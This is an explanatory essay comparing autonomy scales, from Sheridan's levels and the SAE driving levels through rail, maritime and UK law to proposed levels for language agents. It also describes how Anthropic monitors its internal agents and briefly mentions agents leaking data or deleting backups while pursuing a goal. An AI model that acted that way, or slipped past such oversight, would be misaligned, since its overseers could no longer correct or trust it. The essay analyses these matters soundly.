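| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the operator |
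| 8 | Carries it out and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Carries it out and determines whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how the computer advises the operator, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the operator learns after the computer has acted. The step from 5 to 6 matters most in practice. If the operator has left the room, the arm stays still at level 5, which requires approval, but moves at level 6 once the time to veto runs out.

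The scale covers only one decision, but a person or machine also has to find the instrument before lifting it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can range from manual to automatic. The undersea system might scan the sea bed automatically, leave the operator to interpret the sonar picture and choose the grip, and then close the arm automatically. A single number can't describe this system's automation because the level is high for two functions and low for the other two.

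Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose what to automate. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer would pick a level of automation for each function, then consider its effects on the operator, such as workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The designer would next consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

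Researchers still dispute whether the model predicts those effects. In an exchange with David Kaber, another specialist, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and real-life observations. Both sides wanted research to move from artificial laboratory tasks towards the problems that designers of real systems face. The four functions are still a useful checklist for describing a system, even if they are a poor guide to how its operator will cope.

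### What the driving levels grade

The J3016 standard defines six levels of driving automation. Its current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's equivalent text appears in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The levels depend on three concepts.

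The **dynamic driving task** is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel, so even in a Level 5 car, the user chooses where to go.

The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work. It can include road type, speed, weather, light and lane markings.

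The **fallback** is the response when the system fails or the car is about to leave its operational design domain. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
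| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | User on standby | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

An SAE level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can have features at different levels. SAE's example is a car with Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, Level 1 lane centring and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise the level, because it acts only briefly. Conventional cruise control doesn't either, because it holds a speed without responding to anything on the road.

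The levels also describe the roles that the designers intended, regardless of what people do in practice. A driver who uses Level 1 cruise control and ignores the road is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. SAE states that observation alone can't establish a feature's level. A car might travel a thousand kilometres without any help and still be at Level 2 if its manufacturer expects the driver to watch the road. The manufacturer sets the level through the feature's design and user instructions. This is a weakness when rules depend on the level, because a law that applied only from Level 3 upwards would give a manufacturer a reason to tell drivers to keep watching and to call the feature Level 2.

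### One motorway, three levels

Suppose Ruth is driving on a motorway and switches on a feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the traffic ahead. On a clear stretch, the car could behave identically at Levels 2, 3 and 4, with nobody touching the wheel, but what Ruth has to do differs at each level.

| Situation | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Ruth watches the road and the feature | Ruth can stop watching but must be ready to drive | Ruth is a passenger and can sleep |
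| A ladder lies in the lane | Ruth has to notice it and act if the feature does not | The system has to detect it and respond | The system has to detect it and respond |
| Police divert traffic at a crash, which the feature can't handle | Ruth takes over, with or without a warning | The system alerts Ruth and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she takes over | The system may invite Ruth to drive, but she need not |
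| Ruth does not react | The fallback fails, though some cars brake to a halt | The fallback fails, though the car may have a separate function that stops it in its lane | The system brings the car to a minimal risk condition |

At Level 3, the system takes over the job of watching the road from Ruth, and at Level 4 it takes over the fallback as well. Level 3 is the most awkward, because Ruth may look away but has to be driving again soon after an alert. She also has to react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if no alert comes. The definition of Level 3 assumes that she can do this, but whether people can is an empirical question.

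A Level 3 system may sometimes manage without Ruth, for example by pulling over where the hard shoulder is empty. It remains at Level 3 unless it can reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed within its domain. Ruth also loses some control at Level 4. Features at Levels 1 to 3 switch off as soon as she requests it, while a Level 4 system may delay handing control back to her.

The Level 4 feature's operational design domain ends with the motorway, so Ruth still has to drive the last few kilometres home herself. If she sleeps past her exit, the car stops somewhere safe when the motorway ends.

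SAE treats a level without an operational design domain as an incomplete description. It calls the level and domain together a "usage specification", for example "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres". The level and the domain vary independently, but SAE acknowledges that it combines them into a single scale for simplicity. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because they run on enclosed tracks, where nothing unexpected can get in their way. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. A manufacturer may also limit a feature for non-technical reasons, restricting it to places where the company expects to earn money or can accept the risk.

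Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, so the system has to handle any road in its region, in all conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. It may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible person would.

People can also remain involved at the higher levels. SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. If a driverless Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in the road, a remote assistant might look through its cameras, see an empty bag and tell it to proceed. The vehicle still drives itself, so it remains at Level 4. If the person steers and brakes instead, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation. A fleet of Level 4 taxis could therefore employ many remote assistants, and its level would not indicate how often they have to help.

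### How the standard has changed

In SAE International's first version of its driving automation levels, *Automated driving* (2014), Level 4 covered "some driving modes" and Level 5 covered all of them. The 2021 edition advises against the terms "driving mode", "autonomous" and "self-driving", and uses the more precise "operational design domain" in place of driving modes. The 2014 definition of Level 4 also mentioned a driver who fails to answer a request to intervene. In the 2021 edition, only Level 3 has such requests, because a Level 4 passenger has no duty to respond.

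SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 among the main revisions to J3016, and includes discussion of the changes by Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Wendling explains that the committee wanted to keep J3016 general, like a constitution, and leave the detail to other groups.

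SAE does not appear to have replaced its April 2021 edition, which the standards seller DIN Media still listed as current in August 2026. iTeh Standards lists the ISO edition as "to be revised", so a new version may be coming.

### Trains, ships, surgery and drones

Railways grade automation largely by which staff remain on the train. At grade 2, the system moves the train between stations, but a driver in the cab can take over and usually works the doors. At grade 3, the train has an attendant but no driver, and at grade 4 it can run with no staff on board. This works well because the track limits where the train can go, so the scale can say little about the surroundings.

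The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, used four degrees of autonomy to review its rules for ships. A degree-one ship has a crew and some automated processes. A degree-two ship is controlled remotely with a crew on board, a degree-three ship is controlled remotely without one, and a degree-four ship makes its own decisions. The degrees reflect both where people are and whether they are in control, so a higher degree does not always mean more independence. For example, someone on shore may order every turn of a degree-three ship.

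In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six autonomy levels for medical robots, with names close to SAE's. At their Level 3, the robot's software generates strategies and the surgeon selects one. At Level 4, the robot can make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. A Level 4 car needs no supervision from anyone inside it, so someone who knew only the driving levels could wrongly assume that a Level 4 surgical robot needs no supervising doctor.

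Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separately rates the complexity of a system's mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. A robot that mows a fenced field all day without help needs people less than one that searches a collapsed building with an occasional hint from its operator, but the search robot does a harder job in a harder place. A scale that graded only human involvement would rank the mower higher. NIST's three ratings show what each robot can do, but they take more work to produce, and anyone who wants a single grade still has to decide how much weight to give each rating.

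### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

Some engineers concluded that autonomy levels do more harm than good. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had funded. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department abandon the levels.

Its main argument is that when a mission has many parts, a single grade for the whole vehicle hides who does each job at each stage, which designers need to know. A surveillance drone might take off and follow a planned route automatically while one person steers the camera and another studies the pictures. If it loses its radio link, it might return to base without help. The drone is at several levels at once, and the mixture changes during the flight.

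The Board also objected to using levels as a development plan. It argued that programme managers who aim for the next level add functions to the machine and neglect the people who work with it, which produces brittle equipment that needs extra staff when something unexpected happens. The Board blamed a misreading of Sheridan, whose taxonomy described how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment. Others had turned it into a sequence of development goals.

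Instead of levels, the Board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways. They would consider each rank of user, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of the mission, and track the division of work through each phase of the mission. They would also state trade-offs openly, such as whether to optimise the system for expected situations or make it cope better with surprises. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) still presented this framework to the defence industry.

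The objection to a single grade for a whole vehicle is sound, and Parasuraman and colleagues had already supported it by dividing automation into four functions. The claim that levels caused brittle designs is less well supported. The Board also reported that the military had rushed unmanned systems into combat with too little training and too few resources, and it didn't separate the effects of haste from the effects of levels.

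SAE's scale avoids part of the criticism because it grades one feature at a time, while that feature is in use. Ruth's car can be at Level 0 on the slip road, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 0 again near her house. The scale also covers only driving, not the purpose of the journey, so its subject is narrower than a military mission. But a car's level indicates little about how well the driver and the system work together, which was the Board's chief concern. Two Level 3 cars could differ greatly in how clearly they alert their drivers.

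The Board's framework may help an engineer who is designing a drone, but a buyer or a legislator can't use three views of a system as a label. The website War on the Rocks noted a more basic problem with such labels, which is that different writers rarely define the levels of autonomy the same way.

### A ladder of progress or safety

SAE describes its levels, numbered 0 to 5, as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". The numbering can suggest that 5 is the best, but SAE rejects this reading, and the headings in the 2021 edition use the phrase "Level or Category". The levels specify no crash rate or minimum standard of driving, so a poor Level 4 shuttle could crash more often than a careful driver with a good Level 2 feature.

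Reading the levels as stages of progress is slightly better, but it also fails in many cases. A Level 4 feature must do more than a Level 3 one on the same motorway in the same weather, but the comparison means little across different domains, as the airport shuttles show. A manufacturer that doubts drivers can take over in time might also sensibly skip Level 3 and go straight from Level 2 to a Level 4 feature with a small domain.

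The misreading persists partly because SAE did not design every detail of the scale for all the people who now read it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale. The public sees the levels in the media, and some people consider them when buying a car. Kim and colleagues found that the levels were not clear enough for these groups, and that the topics the scale covers did not match what the groups wanted to know. The researchers want SAE to update the scale but concluded that "proposing a clearly better taxonomy is far from straightforward".

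The scale has been more successful as a shared vocabulary. Kim and colleagues found that manufacturers and policymakers use it in their own work and with outsiders, and that specialist terms make such communication more efficient. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that the US Department of Transportation had adopted the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, which helped make them a de facto global standard. For engineers, a level also implies design requirements. A Level 3 design needs an alert that leaves enough time to respond, and a Level 4 design needs a way to stop safely without help from passengers. However, SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal, and they do not determine who pays or who goes to court after a crash.

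### The British alternative

British law starts from that question of responsibility. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a "self-driving test" rather than a scale from 0 to 5. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and that no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Ruth's Level 2 feature would fail, however well it drove, because she has to watch the road.

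For each feature that passes, the government's authorisation must specify one of two modes. With a "user-in-charge" feature, a person sits in position to take control but is not driving. A "no-user-in-charge" feature needs no such person, and the Act provides for a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The authorisation must also specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test. The Act does not use the levels, but these specified locations and circumstances are very close to an operational design domain.

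The Act also covers matters that SAE's levels leave out. It requires the government to set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), by the road-safety body PACTS, lists the duties the user keeps, including roadworthiness, maintenance and taking back control when the vehicle gives notice.

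The Act is stricter about the handover than SAE's Level 3. When a vehicle must be able to issue a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control by the end of a set period, the government must impose further requirements as far as is reasonably practicable. Users with disabilities must be able to perceive the demand, and the period must be long enough for the user to prepare. The vehicle must drive safely during that period and give another signal when it ends. If the user still hasn't taken over, the vehicle must deal with the situation safely.

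SAE would allow Ruth's Level 3 system to rely on her for the fallback, perhaps with a separate function that stops the car in its lane if she fails to respond. Under the Act, someone would have to decide whether stopping in a live motorway lane is safe enough. The two British modes therefore do not correspond exactly to SAE levels. A feature with a user in charge might be at Level 3 or Level 4, and what matters legally is whether Ruth has a fair chance to take over and whether the car remains safe enough if she does not.

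This approach makes it clearer to drivers whether they may look away and who is liable if they do. It helps engineers less when they have to divide up the driving task, so SAE's vocabulary is likely to remain useful in Britain too. How well the Act works in practice is still unknown. In the version current to 12 June 2026, its authorisation scheme was still marked as prospective, so the government could not yet use it to approve a car.

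## Autonomy levels proposed for language agents

Researchers have proposed several autonomy scales for language agents. Most have five or six similarly numbered levels, but the scales measure different things. Some measure what the design leaves for the user to do, others how much the agent can do without help, and one how much of a particular task the agent does.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role its design gives the user. Their example agent can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

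At Level 1 the user is an **operator**. She plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser, summarises a report if she asks, and offers to complete her code when she starts analysing a dataset. It takes no action unless she invokes it or accepts its suggestion.

At Level 2 she is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, which she can edit directly, and the two divide the work. She might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis herself. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. She can edit the agent's text in their shared document, and if the agent starts inventing references, she can take over that part of the work.

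At Level 3 the user is a **consultant** and may no longer be able to take over or edit the agent's output. She can still pause the agent, comment on its findings and request changes, which the agent then makes. The agent asks for her views as it works, for example about which literature to explore further.

At Level 4 she is an **approver**. She can specify in advance which actions need her consent, but the agent shows her its plan only for information. It contacts her when it can't continue alone, for example because a website needs her password, or when an action is consequential enough to need her approval. While a Level 3 agent might ask what she wants from the report before writing it, a Level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm.

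At Level 5, the user is an **observer**. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't give the agent any input. If the agent runs into an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it.

Level 5 is therefore narrower than "fully autonomous" sounds. An agent that works all night without contacting anyone is still below Level 5 if its user could have corrected it during that time. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors.

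The scale also combines several kinds of control: who makes the plan, who can edit the work, and when the agent has to wait. The levels are defined as if these change together. A developer could easily build an agent that rarely asks for anything but lets its user take over at any moment, which would fit partly at Level 2 and partly at Level 4.

### The driving levels, adapted

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from the SAE driving levels. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, so their scale depends partly on what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues' scale depends on how the agent's developers intend it to work. In the table, the "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or a group.

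| Level | What the agent can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: None | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: Restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all the others |
| A.2: Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3: Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
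| A.5: Full | All tasks | Nothing |

They argue that autonomy is only part of what a regulator needs to know, and add a second scale for efficacy, the agent's ability to affect its environment. A financial adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

Efficacy depends on how much the agent can change and where it acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three types of environment. A simulated environment is a closed space, such as a game, that can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, the agent moves or changes real objects directly.

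| Where the agent acts | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated environment | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical environment | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the grades for agents that only observe, the matrix follows simple addition. Count constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact as 1, 2 and 3, and the three environments as 0, 1 and 2. Then:

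efficacy = impact + environment

A robot with a few limited movements scores 1 + 2 = 3, and a system with intermediate impact that works through human intermediaries scores 2 + 1 = 3. Moving from a mediated environment to a physical one therefore adds as much to the score as moving from constrained to intermediate impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no evidence that these steps are equal. They call the grades heuristics and suggest that the weights may need to change, or that the matrix might need more dimensions, such as speed and reversibility.

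A larger problem is that many language agents fit none of the three environments. An agent that transfers money or deletes a production database changes the real world without a human intermediary but doesn't move any tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when equipped with tools, E.3 for acting mainly in a mediated environment, although they noted that it could also affect the world more directly through other software. A separate row for live digital systems would fit such agents better.

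The E.0 grade for agents that only observe is also too lenient, because an agent that can only read may still affect the world by leaking what it reads, as EchoLeak showed.

The two scales are meant to be read together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both significantly limited and robustly aligned, meaning they reliably serve the intended goals. This condition is close to Feng and colleagues' exception for closed environments.

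### Levels for measuring progress in AI

Other scales were designed to track AI progress, so they grade ability or results. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. An "emerging" system is comparable to unskilled people. The higher levels compare systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale grades breadth separately, so the Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a narrow virtuoso system.

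The same paper has a separate autonomy scale that runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. It links each role to the level of performance that would make it feasible. These roles describe the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues' roles describe the user, so "consultant" refers to the AI on one scale and the user on the other. Morris and colleagues think greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but not compulsory. Feng and colleagues go further and argue that a capable agent can be useful at every level, including the lowest.

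The scale behind Anthropic's measurements of its own research grades tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks involved in building AI systems, such as monitoring a training run for faults. The name refers to O\*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each task:

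- **0, not used:** AI adds nothing.
- **1, marginal:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up, but doesn't change how people do the work.
- **2, assists:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything.
- **3, collaborates:** AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
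- **4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- **5, autonomous:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic adopted these levels, labelled AL0 to AL5, for the R&D Automation Index it published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. None was at AL5. Under Anthropic's description of that level, which is stricter than Epoch AI's, a system would identify a problem, then devise, develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

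IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic based its figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. The company organised these into a hierarchy of 542 items, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and having one Claude model judge another's findings doesn't make them independent. The percentage also depends on how the company divides the work into tasks and weights them. If Anthropic split one routine task that Claude leads into five and counted them equally, the index would rise even though the work hadn't changed.

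The index also gives little information about how important the AI-led tasks are. The evaluation organisation METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

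AL4 also does not indicate how closely anyone watches the agents. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of them. A researcher can supervise a task at AL4 by checking its results without seeing most of the actions that produced them.

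### One coding agent, several grades

Suppose some customers of Priya's online shop are paying twice because they click "Pay" twice. She asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent makes its own plan, edits a copy of the shop's code and runs tests in a container, which is a sealed-off part of the computer. It needs her approval to install new software or to move the finished change into the live shop. She can interrupt it or edit the files herself at any time.

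The table applies each scale's definitions to this agent, then to two altered versions. In one, Priya switches to a weaker model. In the other, she lets the agent update the live shop without approval but still requires approval for new software.

| Scale | Original agent | Weaker model | Live updates without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: user's role | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
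| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | A.3 | Perhaps A.2 | A.4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: efficacy | E.3 | E.3 or lower | Probably above E.3 |
| Epoch AI: automation of this repair | 4 | Perhaps 3 | 5, if Priya doesn't supervise or check the repair |
| Morris and colleagues: performance | Depends on a comparison with skilled programmers | Lower | Unchanged |

With the weaker model, the agent still waits for Priya at the same two points, so the role designed for her is unchanged. But she may have to direct the work closely and assemble the repair from usable pieces, which Epoch AI calls collaboration. The weaker model also lowers the agent's performance.

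Letting the agent update the live shop has the opposite effect. Its skill stays the same, but it can now complete the whole repair alone unless the repair needs new software. That fits A.4, which covers agents that can do everything in certain circumstances. Its efficacy also rises because a mistake can reach customers without passing through Priya, though the matrix has no exact place for it.

Feng and colleagues' level is the same in all three columns, even though Priya removed the approval that protected her customers. The agent still counts as Level 4 because it still needs approval for some action. The original grade is also debatable, since Priya's freedom to edit files and take over is typical of Level 2. A more detailed description would list the actions that need approval.

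The Epoch AI grade applies only to this repair. If Priya asked the same agent to decide which products the shop should sell, she might use its answer as one suggestion among many, and the grade for that task would be 1 or 2. The same agent can therefore get a 4 for one task and a 2 for another.

### A single level or a profile

Proposals disagree about how much a single grade can convey. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour an "agentic profile" that grades autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity (how hard the agent's goals are to break down and pursue) and generality. In their best example, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools have the same autonomy grade, A.3, but different efficacy grades. AlphaGo gets E.1 because it can affect only a game of Go, while Claude gets E.3 because it can operate a computer and work in many fields. A regulator who saw only the autonomy grade would apply the same rules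 to both systems.

Profiles also make changes to an agent easier to see. If a developer gives a model a payment tool, the agent's efficacy rises even if its approval steps stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regularly reassessing agents for each deployment because new tools, memory or users can alter a profile.

It is hard to decide which dimensions an agent's profile should include. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which is consistency in memory, context and intent over time. It includes learning, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't grade separately, but leaves out generality. Neither list has a dimension for permissions. Two assessors could therefore produce careful profiles of the same agent that are hard to compare, and a buyer would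 still have to work out how much each entry matters.

A single level is easier to use when someone has one decision to make. Priya mainly needs to know whether she will have to plan, advise or just approve. Developers who combine agents from different companies have a similar need. Feng and colleagues point out that a group of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that developers would struggle to correct it.

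A level works less well as a measure of danger, as an example from Feng and colleagues shows. In it, a Level 5 agent can earn money on its own, while a Level 4 agent needs a user's approval first. If a safety test ran both without a user, only the Level 5 agent would look worrying. But if the user would simply click "approve", the two agents pose similar risks.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools and environment fixed when they compare levels, and their proposed certificates would tie each level to those details. Each certificate would in effect be a small profile, much as SAE pairs a driving level with an operational design domain. A longer description could give the user's role as the autonomy level and also list the agent's tools, its permissions and the actions that need approval. A single number is enough for explaining to users what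 their part in the work will be, but regulators should not use it to decide how strictly to treat an agent.

### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose assigning an agent's autonomy level by inspecting the code that connects the model to its tools and users. This costs less than running the agent, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment.

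Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for building agents. They used criteria developed for AutoGen and scored each application on five attributes. The first two attributes concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. The numbers in brackets show how many applications received each score.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
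|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preset tools (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power (1) | Protected container (2) | Internet and the local machine (7) |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps (2) | Flexible but finite (5) | No set end (3) |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
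| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

Many of the scores depend on a single setting. For example, developers can set AutoGen's "human input mode" to "always", "terminate" or "never". Another setting determines whether code runs inside a container.

The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), slightly lower for the environment (0.60), and much lower for observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). Actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the main setting may not show everything an agent can do. Observability was hard to score because it was difficult to tell whether a log would help the user or only the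 developer.

Two of the applications show how a single setting can mislead. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team, which writes software, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data, as having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that do not. Their scoring rules put mixed settings in the middle, but their results put GraphRAG at the lowest level of autonomy for human involvement and Dream Team at the highest.

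Even a correct score can hide important differences. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Code also can't show how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation, and outsiders can't use the method when a company keeps its code private.

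The study's most practical finding is that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container. The makers of a framework can therefore influence the autonomy of many agents that other people build with it. The study covered only ten applications, five chosen for their popularity and five because they seemed especially significant, so it can't show how common each arrangement is among agents in general.

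### Testing an agent with a user on standby

Feng and colleagues agree that code inspection is a useful start, but they also want to observe the agent working with a user. They propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches that rate, the tester grades it Level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with Level 4 involvement, such as approving and rejecting actions, then adds advice as at Level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. Records of each round show what kind of help made the difference. To save money, the tester can start at the level they expect and work up or down.

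The paper proposes this test but reports no results from it. The test also seems to conflict with the paper's main argument, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. If that is right, a test that keeps adding help until the agent succeeds may not measure autonomy.

Suppose a tester gives Priya's agent 100 repairs and requires 80 successes. With no user present, the agent completes none, because nobody approves the final step. With approvals, it completes 85, so the tester grades it Level 4, which matches its design. If Priya then installs the weaker model and changes nothing else, the agent completes 65 repairs with approvals and 82 when the tester also gives advice. The tester now grades it Level 3, although its design is the same. It would have stayed at Level 4 if the tester had required only 60 successes.

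The result also depends on how the tester handles the approval step. If the tester removes it for the first round to see what the agent can do alone, the original agent might complete 85 repairs and be graded Level 5, even though Priya's version can't finish any repair without her. An agent that accepts no input is Level 5 by design, but a poor one receives no level because it fails the first round and can't take part in the later ones.

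Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but they design theirs to find the minimum involvement "needed" for success. The two can differ, since an agent may request approval as a safety check when it could succeed without it, or need advice it never requests.

The objection is therefore sound if the test result is supposed to show which level a developer chose. The test can still help the developer choose, because it estimates the highest level at which an agent performs well enough. The developer could reasonably set the actual level lower. In the example, Priya would learn that the weaker model needs her advice as well as her approval.

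Verifying the chosen level requires a different test, in which the tester gives the agent tasks it can complete alone and checks whether it still stops wherever its design requires, including when the user is slow to reply. The tester can inspect the code to judge how much testing is necessary. If separate software blocks every live update until Priya approves it, a few trials and a search for other routes to the live shop may be enough. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, the tester needs many more trials, because the model's output may vary between runs.

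## Whether driving levels carry over to open-ended goals

Driving levels work partly because the job of driving hardly changes from one trip to the next. But people often give a language agent only a goal and leave it to work out what the job involves.

Suppose Nadia runs operations at a company that sells concert tickets online, and she tells an agent to "cut our cloud bill by 20%". The company rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider for $50,000 a month, so the agent has to save $10,000. After reading the invoices, it might have these options:

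| Step | Monthly saving | If the step is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and usage records | None | Nothing changes, though confidential prices are now in the agent's prompt |
| Switch off test servers at night | $2,500 | A developer working late has to switch one back on |
| Move the ticket site to smaller servers | $3,000 | The site may crash in a busy hour; going back takes minutes, but the company has lost the sales |
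| Move old files to slower, cheaper storage | $1,000 | Getting a file back takes hours and costs a fee |
| Sign a three-year contract for a discount | $3,500 | The company pays for three years even if it needs fewer servers |
| Delete old backups | $3,500 | Nobody notices until someone needs one |

The first four steps save $6,500 between them, or 13%. To reach 20%, the agent has to sign the contract or delete the backups.

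### The case for borrowing the levels

Jim Reavis, head of the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, argues in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) for a six-level scale modelled on the driving levels. At Level 0 the agent only gives information. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a plan that the agent then carries out. A Level 3 agent acts alone within set boundaries and asks a person when it reaches one of them. A Level 4 agent works across a broad scope while people watch for anything abnormal. A Level 5 agent sets its own goals, which Reavis thinks no company should allow today.

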